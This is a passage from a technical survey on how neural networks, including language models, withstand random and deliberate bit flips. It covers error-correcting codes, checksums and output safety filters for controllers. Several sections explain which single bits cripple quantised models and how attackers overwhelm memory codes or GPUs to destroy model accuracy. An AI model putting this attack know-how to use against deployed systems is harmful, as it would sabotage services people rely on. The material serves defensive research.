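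Stutz and colleagues also show how much the range matters. Flipping 0.05% of the bits raised the error to 86% when the whole network shared one range, but to 5.5% when each layer had its own. Restricting the weights to ±0.1 during training reduced the error at 1% flips from 32% to 8.9%, but raised the error without flips by half a percentage point.

Stutz and colleagues attribute this last improvement to the network using many weights instead of relying on a few large ones. Training rewards confident predictions, which require large differences between scores. If no single weight can be large, the network has to produce those differences with many weights, and each one matters less. The smaller range alone doesn't explain the improvement, because dividing every weight by ten cuts the damage from flips to a tenth but also shrinks the scores, so the label is as easy to change as before. To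 test their explanation, they trained a network with a limit of ±0.15 to be only 90% confident. Its error at 1% flips was 29%, against 13% with the usual training target. Clay and Séquin's approach also relies on many small contributions, but here the network learns to spread the contributions over its existing neurons.

### Sparsity, width, activation functions and depth

The formula for one neuron also explains why sparse networks do better, since halving the number of non-zero inputs halves the leading term. Bacellar and colleagues found that networks with at least 90% of their connections removed kept their accuracy at higher flip rates than dense networks of equal storage size. Pruning had no consistent effect in Dangarikar and Merkel's tests, but the faults they injected set weights to zero, which cannot produce a large value.

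Wide networks lost more accuracy than narrow ones. At a flip rate of p = 10<sup>−5</sup>, a network with 1,024 hidden neurons lost nearly 40% of its accuracy on MNIST, while one with 64 lost very little. A simple explanation is that the wider network had sixteen times as many 32-bit floating-point weights, so about eight top exponent bits flipped in it on average, compared with half a bit in the narrow one. Bacellar and colleagues instead attribute the difference to the second term of the formula, which can grow with the square of the number of inputs, but that term is far too small to matter at this flip rate.

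Bounded activation functions limit large errors, as the sigmoid does in El Mhamdi and Guerraoui's theory. A step function, which outputs only 0 or 1, also blocks any error that doesn't push the sum across the threshold. In the tests, rectifier networks failed at the lowest flip rates, and step-function networks failed at the highest.

For depth, Bacellar and colleagues use a simplified model in which every layer adds a squared error ν and multiplies the squared error from earlier layers by λ². After L layers, the total is

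$$\nu\,\frac{1-\lambda^{2L}}{1-\lambda^2}$$

If λ² is 0.5, the total never exceeds 2ν, however deep the network is. If λ² is 2, it reaches 63ν after six layers. Deeper networks lost accuracy sooner in the experiments, although they also had more weights that could fail.

### Networks made of lookup tables

Lookup-table networks combine all these properties. Each neuron uses a few binary inputs as an address into a table and returns the bit stored there. With six inputs, the table has 64 entries. The last layer counts the ones for each class, and the network predicts the class with the highest count. The network has no weights to multiply, and training sets the table entries directly.

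A flipped entry in the lookup table affects only one of the 64 input patterns, while a wrong weight in an ordinary neuron affects every input for which that connection is active. Bacellar and colleagues conclude that larger tables reduce the error exponentially. This is true for a single flip, but a larger table also has more bits that can flip. If each bit flips with probability p, a lookup returns the wrong bit with probability p, whatever the table's size.

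More importantly, no error can exceed one bit. A wrong output in the last layer changes one score by one vote, so a class that leads by 20 votes still wins if any 19 of these outputs are wrong. The effects of faults in earlier layers are harder to bound, because a wrong bit makes every later table that uses it read from a different address.

Bacellar and colleagues tested these networks on MLPerf Tiny, a benchmark suite for small devices, with tasks such as recognising digits and spoken keywords. At a flip rate of one in a thousand, floating-point networks lost about 62% of their accuracy on average, while lookup-table networks lost almost none. The table compares lookup-table networks with the benchmark's standard convolutional networks at higher flip rates.

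| Share of bits flipped | Lookup-table networks | Floating-point networks |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | almost unaffected | random guessing |
| 10% | 2% drop in accuracy | random guessing |
| 20% | 8% drop in accuracy | random guessing |
| 50% | random guessing | random guessing |

Lookup-table networks can be slightly less accurate when nothing fails, and nobody has yet replaced a large convolutional network or transformer with one built entirely from tables. The theory and the tests also assume that bits flip independently, but a failed memory line or a burst of errors can damage many entries at once. Bacellar and colleagues warn that their formulas may then underestimate the error.

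### Single bits that ruin a quantised network

Some parts of a quantised network are much more fragile than its small integer weights. In *One Flip Away from Chaos*, Gongye and Fei (2024) flipped each of the roughly 47,000 bits in the compiled file of a small digit classifier, one at a time, and ran the result on a commercial accelerator. About a fifth of the flips crashed the program, froze the device or caused a severe loss of accuracy. Only 0.33% of the flips in bits that store weights and biases did so.

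The most general weakness found is the scale factor, an integer by which the hardware divides each layer's sums to fit them back into 8 bits. In one example, this integer is 134 (10000110 in binary), and flipping its top bit changes it to 6 (00000110). The results become about 22 times too large, most of them end up at the limits of the 8-bit range, and the classifier does no better than guessing. Clipping can't help, because the wrong values are inside the permitted range. In ResNet-18, an ImageNet classifier, flipping the top bit of a single layer's scale factor reduced accuracy to the level of guessing for more than half of the layers. In the larger ResNet-50, this happened for 35% of layers.

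Bacellar and colleagues' theory covers this case, since an error in the scale factor S multiplies the neuron's entire sum. Random flips rarely hit a scale factor. In a layer with 100,000 8-bit weights, a 32-bit scale factor and an 8-bit offset, only about one bit in 20,000 belongs to the two shared values. An attacker who can choose which bits to flip could still target them.

Biases are another weak point. Many frameworks store them as 32-bit integers to preserve accuracy, and as with floating-point numbers, this format can represent values far larger than the network uses. Even if a bias needs only 16 bits, flipping one of the highest bits can change it by a billion quantization steps. *Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters* reports that one random flip in a bias reduced a ResNet18's accuracy by a median of 75 percentage points, while the median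 loss from a flip in an 8-bit weight was zero. Storing the weights with 4 or 6 bits did not remove the weakness, because the biases still had 32 bits.

### Why one weight can matter so much in a language model

*SBFA* (2025) found that even in large language models with 8-bit weights, flipping one well-chosen bit was often enough to reduce accuracy to almost zero, and that larger models were not reliably safer.

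*Rotated Robustness* (Liu and Chen, 2026) traces such failures to the activations, which multiply every weight error. Language models have a few input channels (positions in the list of activations) whose values are far larger than the rest. In OPT-125M, a small language model, one channel reached about 6 while its neighbours mostly stayed between −0.2 and 0.2. A weight error in that channel therefore changes the output at least 30 times as much as the same error in most neighbouring channels.

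Liu and Chen measured the damage by perplexity, which indicates how poorly a model predicts text and would be 1 for perfect prediction. They flipped about three in every 10,000 weight bits of OPT-125M at random and repeated this 500 times. In most runs perplexity stayed near normal, but in 26 it exceeded 100, and in the worst it reached 6,442. They then searched for individual flips that could cause such a collapse:

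| Model | Perplexity before the flip | After one flip | Rank of the affected channel by largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-125M | 25 | 2,480 | 2nd of 768 |
| Llama-2-7B | 5.2 | 21,800 | 1st of 4,096 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6.1 | 428,000 | 1st of 3,584 |

Three cases can't show that every such failure has this cause, but chance is very unlikely to produce these ranks.

### Spreading the large activations

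Rotated Robustness, the defence that Liu and Chen propose, mixes the channels so that no single weight meets the whole of a large activation. Let X be the activations entering a layer, W its weights and Q an orthogonal matrix. The transposed matrix Q<sup>T</sup> reverses the rotation by Q, so

$$XW = (XQ)(Q^{T}W)$$

The designer calculates Q<sup>T</sup>W once and stores it in place of W. When the model runs, it only has to calculate XQ.

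With two channels, the mixing step replaces the values a and b with (a + b)/√2 and (a − b)/√2. If the activations are 6 and 0.2 and the weights are 0.1 and 0.3, the output is 0.66. Mixing changes the activations to 4.38 and 4.10 and the weights to 0.283 and −0.141, but the output stays the same. An error of 1 in the first weight now changes the output by 4.38 instead of 6. Each further round of mixing spreads a large value over twice as many channels and divides its contribution to each by √2. An activation of 6 spread over 4,096 channels contributes only 0.09 to each. To save time, the method mixes the channels with the largest activations more thoroughly than the others.

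The rotation doesn't by itself reduce the average error from random flips. In the formula for one neuron, the leading term depends on the sum of the squared inputs, which a rotation leaves unchanged. If the range of the weights stays the same, the rotation replaces a few disastrous errors with many moderate ones, and the mean squared error doesn't change. This is still a great improvement for a model that can absorb moderate errors but not disastrous ones.

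Liu and Chen compared their method with QuaRot, a rotation method that makes models easier to quantise. They counted a model as failed when its perplexity exceeded 100.

| | No defence | QuaRot | Rotated Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures in 1,000 runs with random flips, Qwen2.5-7B | 3.4% | 0 | 0 |
| Chosen flips until failure, OPT-125M | at most 18 | 40 | 79 |
| Chosen flips until failure, SmolLM2-360M | at most 18 | 43 | over 100 |
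| Chosen flips until failure, Qwen2.5-0.5B | at most 18 | 80 | 99 |
| Chosen flips until failure, five larger models | at most 18 | over 100 | over 100 |
| Extra time to process a prompt | – | 14–68% | 5–14% |
| Extra time to generate each token | – | 4–15% | 0.5–10% |
| Extra storage | – | 0.02–0.1% | 0.1–0.6% |

For the larger models, most of the protection evidently comes from rotation itself, and the new method's main benefit is speed. Liu and Chen also calculated that an attacker would have to flip between 1,906 and 12,197 bits in the rotated weights, instead of one, to reproduce each of the three disastrous errors. An attacker could succeed with fewer flips by finding a different error, as the failure of OPT-125M after 79 flips shows.

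The identity XW = (XQ)(Q<sup>T</sup>W) holds only in exact arithmetic. The designer has to round the rotated weights to 8 bits again, which slightly changes the undisturbed model. The method also does not bound the output error. Liu and Chen guarantee only that each channel's own contribution shrinks, because activations from different channels can add up after mixing.

Rotated Robustness protects only the weights of the linear layers. Scale factors and the weights of the normalisation layers (which keep activations at a similar size) remain exposed, and these include the parameters in which a single bit flip does the most harm. But in the four language models that *Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters* examined, the parameters outside the 8-bit weight format made up less than 0.04% of the bits, so storing two extra copies of them would add less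 than 0.08% to the model's size.

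## How do error-correcting codes and detection hold up against random and chosen faults?

The bounds on failed neurons, the proofs for flipped bits and the limit that follows from clipping all depend on faults being few or small. Designers use error-correcting codes, checksums and repeated computation to meet this condition. These methods work very well against random bit flips, but a standard memory code can fail after three flips if an attacker chooses where they land.

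### How a code finds a flipped bit

The simplest check is a parity bit, an extra bit that makes the number of ones in a word even. A single flip makes the number odd, which reveals the error but not its position. A second flip makes the number even again, so the check passes despite the errors. *BitFlipScope* (Karamat, Saif and Chamon, 2025) describes a scheme for vision transformers that replaces each parameter's lowest bit with the parity bit, so it needs no extra memory. When a check fails, the scheme sets the parameter to zero. It kept accuracy above 85% up to a rate of two flips per 100,000 bits.

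An error-correcting code has several parity bits, each covering a different set of positions. In a Hamming code, the parity bits sit at positions 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and each data bit is covered by the parity bits whose positions add up to its own, so bit 6 is covered by parity bits 2 and 4. The data bits 1011 become the code word 0110011. If bit 6 flips, checks 2 and 4 fail and check 1 passes. The positions of the failed checks add up to 6, so the hardware flips bit 6 back.

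One more parity bit over the whole word distinguishes one flip from two, because only an odd number of flips changes the overall parity. The hardware can then correct a single flip and report a double one, a scheme called "single error correction, double error detection" (SECDED). It fails on three flips, which change the overall parity just as one flip does. If bits 1, 2 and 4 flip, all three checks fail, and the hardware flips bit 7, which was correct, leaving four wrong bits in the word without raising an alarm.

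Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026) report in *GPUThor* that the error-correcting code on Nvidia's workstation GPUs adds 6.25% to the memory needed. They assume that each byte of code protects 16 bytes of data, although full SECDED protection for 16 bytes would take nine bits.

### Turning an arbitrary error into a zero

Raji, Zaree and Soroush (2025), in *An ECC-based Fault Tolerance Approach for DNNs*, propose SPW, a scheme that gives every parameter its own SECDED code. SPW corrects a single flipped bit and sets the parameter to zero if it detects two. Without zeroing, a weight with two flipped bits could take almost any value in its format, much like the output of a Byzantine neuron. Zeroing the weight reduces the fault to the crash of one connection. If an output weight is 0.02 and the activation is at most 1, zeroing the weight moves the output by at most 0.02.

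They tested SPW on LeNet, a digit classifier with 80,680 weights of 16 bits each. The table shows its median accuracy.

| Share of bits flipped | No protection | SECDED alone | SPW | SPW, at most two flips per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 23.3% | 98.3% | 98.9% | 98.9% |
| 0.1% | 9.8% | 66.5% | 98.9% | 98.9% |
| 1% | 9.9% | 10.0% | 14.0% | 98.7% |
| 10% | 10.0% | 10.0% | about 10% | 30.9% |

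The paper gives 0.992 for SPW at the highest rate, evidently a misprint for 0.0992. Its headline result is three times the accuracy of SECDED alone when 10% of the bits flip. That result comes from the last column, where the experiment put at most two flips in any one parameter.

Real faults have no such limit. If 1% of the bits flip at random, about 1% of the weights receive two flips and about 0.05% (about 40) receive three or more. Setting the weights with two flips to zero barely lowers accuracy. The fall in accuracy from 98.7% to 14% comes from the 40 or so weights with three or more flips, which SPW can't reliably handle.

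SPW increases circuit area by 47.5%, almost all of it for the SECDED code. Tripling the hardware would add 200%.

### A checksum on a matrix product

Memory codes don't detect arithmetic mistakes. For matrix products, which make up most of a network's work, Huang and Abraham introduced a cheap check in 1984. Take the product

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\3&4\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}5&6\\7&8\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}19&22\\43&50\end{pmatrix}$$

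The rows of the result add up to 41 and 93. The machine can also get these sums without the full product, by first adding up the rows of the second matrix, which gives 11 and 15, and then multiplying by the first:

$$1\times 11+2\times 15=41,\qquad 3\times 11+4\times 15=93$$

Suppose a fault changes the 22 to 30. The first row then adds up to 49 instead of 41, an error of 8. The same check on the columns gives expected sums of 62 and 72, but the second column now adds up to 80. The error must be where the first row meets the second column, and subtracting 8 from that entry corrects it.

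For two 4,096 by 4,096 matrices, the row check needs about 0.02% as many multiplications as the product itself. But *Not All Errors Are Equal* points out that checksums also require extra memory accesses, and that memory speed already limits language models more than arithmetic does. The paper therefore proposes checking only selected layers.

The check can't find a weight that was already wrong before the multiplication. If the 8 in the second matrix has become a 9, the first row of the product adds up to 43, and the second calculation also gives 11 + 2 × 16 = 43. To detect this error, the designer has to store the sums 11 and 15 while the weights are still intact. The row check also misses errors of +8 and −8 in the same row because they cancel in the sum, though the column check would still find them.

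### How large an error a checksum misses

Rounding makes the two calculations differ slightly even on a healthy machine, so the check needs a threshold. The classical formula for this threshold works only if the number of terms in each sum, times the relative rounding error, is at most 0.01. For 4,096 terms this product is 0.0005 with 32-bit numbers but about 32 with BF16, so the formula gives no usable threshold for BF16. In *Calibrating the Checksum*, Khosla (2026) measured the differences directly in about 80 million rows from 20,000 fault-free multiplications on one GPU, then extrapolated a threshold that should cause one false alarm per million multiplications.

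Khosla then flipped bits in finished products. The check caught 304 of 400 single flips in the exponent, or 76%, short of the 90% target Khosla had set beforehand. It caught 155 of 200 sign flips and none of 600 cases with flips in the lowest fraction bits.

Many exponent flips escape detection because they make a number smaller, so the error can't exceed the number itself. By Khosla's figures, the threshold corresponds to a difference of about 13 in a row sum, while a typical entry in these products is about 21. A single wrong entry can therefore escape only if it is off by less than roughly 13. This gives designers the kind of limit they need for containment, but it is loose and applies only to the sum of a row.

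A check inside the multiplication routine can catch much smaller errors because it can run before the machine rounds the result to 16 bits. *V-ABFT* (2026) shows that the detection threshold depends on the precision of the output, and that checking before rounding allows a threshold about 1,000 times lower. A simpler test uses the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. Each entry of the result is the dot product of two vectors, so its absolute value can't exceed the product of their lengths. *Revisiting Cauchy-Schwarz Norm Bounds for SDC Detection in LLM Inference* (2026) reports that a check of this type detected faults about as well as V-ABFT in the linear layers of ordinary language models, with substantially less overhead.

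Checksums have performed worse on defective hardware than on injected bit flips. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (2025) tested them on production machines with known faults, and only one machine triggered frequent alarms. The others, 14 of 15 by Khosla's count, triggered few or none. The errors may have been too small, too rare, or outside matrix multiplication. Computing the checksums may also have changed the load on the chip so that the defect appeared less often.

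### Codes built into the weights

Lu, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Repair Brain Damage*, build a checksum into the weights. They set the last row of a weight matrix to minus the sum of the other rows, so the layer's outputs must add up to zero before the activation function is applied. If a layer with three outputs returns 3, −1 and 5, the sum is 7, which indicates an error.

To find the faulty weights, Lu and colleagues impose further random linear constraints on the matrix. When a check fails, they use a linear program to find the smallest total change to the stored weights that makes them satisfy all the constraints again. This usually recovers the original values if only a few weights are wrong. The method finds arithmetic errors by recalculating the layer and comparing the results.

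The method kept accuracy almost unchanged with up to 210 wrong values among the 200,704 first-layer weights on MNIST, and with up to 210 among the 5,120 output-layer weights (4%) on CIFAR-10. The code adds no parameters but restricts the network, requiring the CIFAR-10 layer to satisfy 1,012 constraints. Correction also requires solving a linear program, which takes much longer than decoding a Hamming code and may be too slow for a fast control loop.

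### Repeating the computation, or supervising it

Running a calculation twice doubles the work but reveals an error if the results differ. Neither this nor a majority vote over three runs helps if every run reads the same damaged weight or uses the same defective circuit, so complete protection needs separate copies of the weights and separate hardware. Designers can save resources by tripling only the layers where faults do the most harm, but as Cano-Páez, Entrena and Lindoso (2026) point out in *ESupNNet*, finding those layers takes many fault-injection tests.

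One detection method adds a small network that takes only the classifier's output scores as input and predicts whether a fault has changed the label. In one example, a bit flip made a digit classifier label a 5 as a 7. For a real 7, the score for 6 is usually the lowest, but here it was among the highest. The added network learns such patterns from simulated faults. It increases the number of parameters by 0.32% to 1.13% and leaves the classifier unchanged.

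For five image classifiers, the supervising networks were right in 90% to 96% of cases. They missed 4.6% to 8.6% of the wrong labels and raised false alarms for 2.6% to 12% of the correct ones. Half of the test cases were errors caused by faults, but such errors are rare in operation. At ResNet-50's false-alarm rate of 3.8%, a camera taking 30 images a second would trigger more than one false alarm every second. Cano-Páez and colleagues suggest reloading the parameters and repeating the calculation after an alarm, but doing this so often would be impractical.

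For language models, Karamat and colleagues describe LM-Fix, which regularly runs a fixed test input through the model and compares the result with a stored reference. It needs up to 5% more memory. It misses flips that don't change the result for that input, and an attacker who knows the input could choose such flips.

### Reliable networks from unreliable neurons

All these methods assume that the checking circuit works. *Biological error correction codes generate fault-tolerant neural networks* (Zlokapa, Tan and colleagues, 2022) proves that a network can compute reliably even if every neuron is unreliable, including those that correct errors.

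Von Neumann's repeated voting handles connections that fail completely, but not neurons whose output is always slightly noisy. Averaging N copies reduces the noise only by a factor of √N, so a tenfold reduction takes 100 copies. Zlokapa and colleagues therefore borrow a code from grid cells, nerve cells that help mammals track their location. The code represents a number by its position within several repeating periods. With periods of 3, 4 and 5, the number 7 becomes the fractions 1/3, 3/4 and 2/5, and 8 becomes 2/3, 0 and 3/5. Neighbouring numbers have very different codes, so a decoder can pick the number that best fits a set of noisy fractions. Doubling the number of periods roughly squares the error probability, for example from one in a thousand to one in a million.

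The theorem applies to logical formulas. It states that there are thresholds for the noise and for the failure rate of connections below which noisy neurons can compute a formula of N gates with an error probability of at most any chosen ε. The number of neurons needed grows in proportion to

$$N\log(N/\varepsilon)$$

With ten periods, each repeated 3,000 times, the construction tolerated noise with a standard deviation of about 1.4 and a connection failure rate of about 70%. Zlokapa and colleagues estimate that in the brain the noise has a standard deviation of about 0.5 and the connection failure rate is about 50%.

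This result shows what is possible with a large number of neurons. It covers networks built specifically to carry out logical operations, not an existing image classifier. It also assumes that noise and failures are random and independent, which an attacker's changes are not.

### Why chance is no guide to an attack

Suppose a code word has n bits, the code can correct t flips, and each bit flips independently with probability p. To find the chance that the word has more flips than the code can correct, subtract the chances of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to t flips from 1:

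$$P_{\text{fail}}=1-\sum_{k=0}^{t}\binom{n}{k}\,p^{k}(1-p)^{n-k}$$

At a flip rate of one in a million, a 16-gigabyte model stored with 128 data bits and 8 code bits per word has about 136,000 flipped bits, spread over a billion words. About nine words have two flips, which the hardware should detect. The chance that a particular word has three or more is about 4 × 10<sup>−13</sup>, so the chance that at least one word in the model does is about 1 in 2,400.

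An attacker who can put three flips in one word needs only those three. The formula doesn't apply here because it assumes that flips land independently. Protection against chosen flips depends on the largest number the attacker can put in any one word, which the average flip rate doesn't measure.

An attacker can also overwhelm a code by causing many bit flips. Lin and colleagues produced between 73,000 and 378,000 flips per gigabyte on four types of Nvidia GPU with the memory's error-correcting code switched off. These included 387 double flips and two triple flips within 16 bytes. The most vulnerable GPU had 306 double flips in the tested memory, compared with about 260 expected from independent flips at the same density. The number of flips alone therefore explains most of the double flips.

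With the error-correcting code switched on, one GPU suffered an uncorrectable error about once an hour, and each error made the GPU unusable until it was reset. Some corrupted data still reached running programs, partly because the GPU stopped only several milliseconds after detecting an error. Nvidia had recommended the code as the main defence. OSG (2026) notes in an advisory to research computing centres that the code had stopped earlier attacks on GPU memory but that the new attack overwhelms it.

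### What attacks have achieved

*GPUHammer* (2025), the first Rowhammer attack on Nvidia GPUs, reduced the accuracy of machine learning models by up to 80%. Other researchers have simulated bit flips to find out how few are enough to destroy a model's accuracy. Karamat and colleagues cite one attack that reduced the accuracy of an 8-billion-parameter language model from 67.3% to 0% with three flips, and another that reduced the accuracy of the image classifier ResNet-18 from 69.8% to 0.1% with 13 flips.

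*SANAI* (Rahaman, Lobo and colleagues, 2026) re-implemented such attacks, and ten flips left the same language model with 27% accuracy on four-option multiple-choice questions, close to guessing. Another attack needed 160 flips to reduce its accuracy from 70% to 37%, but the model still wrote fluent text, so a user would notice the damage much later than if it wrote gibberish.

Most of these attacks require the attacker to know the model's parameters, but *Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters* demonstrated one in November 2026 that doesn't. In simulations where every intended flip succeeded, the attack reduced six convolutional networks and four language models to guessing in 81.5% to 100% of runs, and successful runs took a median of at most 24 flips. On a real computer, the median accuracy of all ten models fell to within 2.2 percentage points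 of guessing. Continuing to train the model during the attack gave little protection.

The attack targets the fragile biases and other high-precision parameters of quantised networks. Random bit flips rarely hit these, so testing with them can make a model look safe when it isn't. Many defences protect only the ordinary weights. Physically separating the memory of different programs would stop the attack whichever parameters it targets. One such method uses 7.2% more memory on average, and another uses up to 50% more.

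### Hiding which weights share a code word

Rahaman and colleagues propose SANAI, a defence designed to stop attackers from concentrating bit flips in one code word. It encodes only the highest bits of the weights in the most sensitive layers. The parity bits replace low-order bits in robust layers, where small changes do little harm, so the model needs no extra memory. This scheme has room to protect about 48% of a model.

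A secret key determines which weights share a code word. Suppose a layer has 1,000 code words, each able to correct four flips, and an attacker changes five neighbouring weights. The correction fails if neighbours share a word, but if the key assigns weights to words at random, the chance that all five are in the same word is about one in a trillion.

Rahaman and colleagues tested this with 500 chosen bit flips in ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, using a code that corrects up to four flips per word. When neighbouring weights shared a word, 22 words received more than four flips, including one that received 14, and accuracy fell from 95% to 10.1%. With the keyed arrangement, no word received more than three of the same 500 flips, so SANAI corrected them all and accuracy was 94.9%.

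Shuffling can't increase the total number of flips that a code can correct. For example, 100 code words that correct four flips each can correct at most 400. SANAI shuffles weights only within each layer, so this limit applies to every layer separately. The code also can't repair weights it doesn't cover. For ResNet-18 on ImageNet, SANAI corrected every code word, but accuracy was still only 1.5% because the code covered 10% of the weights and the attack had also damaged others.

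For language models, SANAI can correct any attack that flips only sign bits, even if the arrangement of codewords is public, because each codeword covers 12 weights and can correct 12 flips. After about 1.17 million such flips in the 8-billion-parameter model, SANAI restored the original accuracy exactly. Attacks that flip several bits per weight can still break the code. In a 0.5-billion-parameter model with a public arrangement, about 600 errors did as much damage as 26 flips in the unprotected model. With a secret arrangement, SANAI repaired up to 1,300 errors, but an attacker who has the key can still overload codewords.

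SANAI also tolerates very high rates of random flips. If the parity bits stay intact, 48 bits of each word are exposed, and the formula gives a failure probability of about one in a billion when 3% of the bits flip, 3.4 in a million at 6%, 0.35% at 12% and 15% at 20%. The paper's figure of 1.3 in 10,000 at 3% can't be right, because it is higher than its own figure for 6%. In the tests, ResNet-18 classified 93.1% of CIFAR-10 images correctly when 12% of the bits flipped, and 89.3% when the flips also hit the layers that hold the parity bits.

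With 6% of the bits flipped, the perplexity of the language model Qwen2.5-7B stayed at 7.72, but its accuracy on multiple-choice questions fell from 77.9% to 51.9%. Rahaman and colleagues say the results differ because, in the accuracy test, some of the parity bits were in the layers exposed to flips.

A circuit that checks the weights as the chip loads them adds 0.41% to the area of a small accelerator and causes no delay. It only raises an alarm and leaves the repair to software, so the application must be able to wait for the repair. Rahaman and colleagues also built a version that corrects errors, but when a block had too many bit flips, it made a wrong correction without warning in 44% to 47% of cases. Since SANAI encodes only the quantised weights, a designer still has to protect the biases and other high-precision parameters separately.

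## Can the range be enforced at the output itself?

A designer can also treat the whole network as untrusted and check only its final output. A small program or circuit between the network and the machine it controls corrects or replaces any command that breaks a rule. The check works whether a flipped bias, an altered image or a training mistake caused the bad command, so the designer doesn't need a list of possible faults. But it can only enforce rules that can be checked without knowing the right command.

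### Limits on value and rate of change

The simplest rule keeps every command within a fixed safe set, bounded by a minimum and a maximum value. The designer only needs to know which commands are acceptable. OpenPilot, an open-source driver-assistance system, accepts accelerations from −3.5 to 2 m/s². A command inside this range can still be badly wrong. For example, *VAP* (2024) describes a hardware error turning a command to slow down into a command to speed up.

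A rate limit caps the change from one command to the next, which requires storing the previous command. With a limit of r per step, n corrupted steps can move the command by at most n × r. Neither the range limit nor the rate limit guarantees anything about where the machine ends up.

### Twenty permitted steering commands

Suppose a car is driving straight ahead at 10 m/s and should continue to do so. Every 20 milliseconds the network sends an angle for the steering wheel, and a limiter allows this angle to change by at most 5 degrees per step. The steering wheel turns 15 times as far as the front wheels, and the axles are 3 metres apart. The kinematic bicycle model, a simplified description of a car that *On Robustness of Lane Detection Models to Physical-World Adversarial Attacks* (2021) also uses, gives the rate at which the car's heading ψ changes:

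$$\dot\psi = \frac{v}{\ell}\tan\delta$$

Here v is the speed, ℓ is the distance between the axles, and δ is the angle of the front wheels. Holding the steering wheel at 5 degrees for one step turns the car by only 0.022 degrees.

Now a fault makes the network output a command for a sharp left turn. If the fault lasts one step, the steering wheel moves to 5 degrees and returns to zero in the next step. If it lasts twenty steps, the wheel turns 5 degrees further at each step and reaches 100 degrees. After the network recovers, the limiter also slows the correction, so straightening the wheel takes another twenty steps.

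| | Fault lasts one step | Fault lasts twenty steps |
|---|---|---|
| Largest change between two commands | 5° | 5° |
| Steering wheel angle when the fault ends | 5° | 100° |
| Sideways error when the fault ends | below 1 mm | 12 cm |
| Sideways error when the steering wheel is straight again | below 1 mm | 65 cm |
| Heading error at that moment | 0.02° | 8.9° |
| Largest sideways error, with the fastest permitted countersteering | below 1 mm | 1.2 m |

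Every command passes the check, but the longer fault can push the car out of its lane. The steering angle determines how fast the heading changes, and the heading determines how fast the car moves sideways. Because the angle also keeps growing, the sideways error increases roughly with the cube of the fault's duration.

Tightening the rate limit therefore gains proportionally less time. *Dirty Road Can Attack* (2020) reports that OpenPilot lets the steering angle change by at most 0.25 degrees every 10 milliseconds, a tenth of the rate in the example. That would reduce the 1.2 metres to about 12 cm, but a fault lasting 2.2 times as long would still cause a 1.2-metre error. Adding a value limit of 30 degrees to the example would reduce the 65 cm to 13 cm, but the car could no longer make turns with a radius below 86 metres, and a two-second fault would still push it 2.2 metres off its path.

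Designers can instead derive the limits from the position error they are willing to accept. *Strategic Safety-Critical Attacks Against an Advanced Driver Assistance System* (2022) reports that OpenPilot's design gives the driver one second before a wrong steering command makes the car deviate significantly. That may be too short, since Chen, Xiao and colleagues (2025) assume an average reaction time of 2.5 seconds in *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System*. In their simulations of steering faults, a driver who reacted within one second prevented 78% of accidents, and one who took 2.5 seconds prevented 48%.

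### Changing a command as little as possible

A rule about the machine's position needs a model of how the machine moves. It also has to exclude states from which an accident can no longer be avoided. A car travelling at 20 m/s that can brake at 5 m/s² needs 40 metres to stop, so braking 30 metres from a wall is too late. The designer therefore needs a set of safe states in which, from every state, some permitted command keeps the machine within the set.

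A predictive safety filter plans several steps ahead. As *Verifiable Model-Free Safety Filters via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines it, the filter takes the network's command û and solves

$$\min_{u_0,\dots,u_{N-1}} \|u_0 - \hat u\|^2$$

under three conditions: all N predicted states are safe, all commands are within their limits, and the last state lies in a set where the machine can remain safe, for instance at a standstill. The machine carries out u<sub>0</sub>, and the filter repeats the calculation at the next step. This is a projection, because it replaces the command with the nearest permitted one.

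A control barrier function avoids the planning. It is a function b of the machine's state that is positive inside the safe set, and the filter lets b shrink by at most a fixed fraction per step. Suppose b is a robot's distance from a wall, the robot can change its speed instantly, and the distance may shrink by at most a tenth every 0.1 seconds. The robot may then approach at up to 5 m/s from 5 metres away and up to 1 m/s from 1 metre away, so it never reaches the wall. According to *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026), such functions take little compute to evaluate but are difficult to construct for nonlinear systems, and they generally exclude some safe states.

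Both filters guarantee that a machine starting in the safe set stays there, provided the model and the measured state are accurate. They don't keep the command within ε of the one an undisturbed network would send. If a fault makes a robot keep steering toward walls, the filter will prevent collisions, but the robot may never reach its destination.

Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, tested a related filter on a modified F-16 fighter jet. The filter simulates a backup manoeuvre, a level 180-degree turn, and finds the smallest safety margin h along the way. It then mixes the pilot's command u<sub>p</sub> with the backup command u<sub>b</sub>:

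$$u = (1-\lambda)\,u_p + \lambda\,u_b, \qquad \lambda = e^{-\beta h}$$

The constant β determines how early the filter intervenes. Far from any limit, λ is close to 0 and the pilot has full control, while at the limit λ is 1 and the backup manoeuvre takes over. The proof assumes that the pilot's command is within the aircraft's normal range. If a network replaces the pilot, the designer has to clip its command first, because a corrupted value of 10<sup>38</sup> would dominate the mixture even at a λ of 0.999.

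During five flights in September 2024, the pilot tried to break through altitude limits and a virtual fence, and the filter prevented this in all 14 tests. It was slightly less successful at keeping the load factor, the acceleration that the pilot feels, between 0.2 and 4 g. The filter only clipped the command, and the aircraft's response overshot the limits by fractions of a g, which was impossible in the simplified model. Singletary and colleagues suggest adding a safety margin to the command or using a more detailed model.

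Filters can also help without such a proof. In *Aero-VPA* (2026), a drone completed one mission in 7 of 36 attempts without an output shield and in 19 or 20 of 36 with one, so almost half of the shielded attempts still failed.

### Handing over to a simpler controller

The Simplex architecture replaces the network's command entirely when necessary. It combines the network with a simple controller that the designer can verify and a monitor that decides which one controls the machine. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) explains that the simple controller only has to maintain or restore safety, which may just mean stopping. It therefore doesn't have to match the network's abilities.

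The designer must find a set R of states from which the simple controller can recover. The network keeps control as long as its next command would keep the machine in R, and otherwise the simple controller takes over. This guarantees that the machine remains recoverable, and the proof requires no knowledge of the network.

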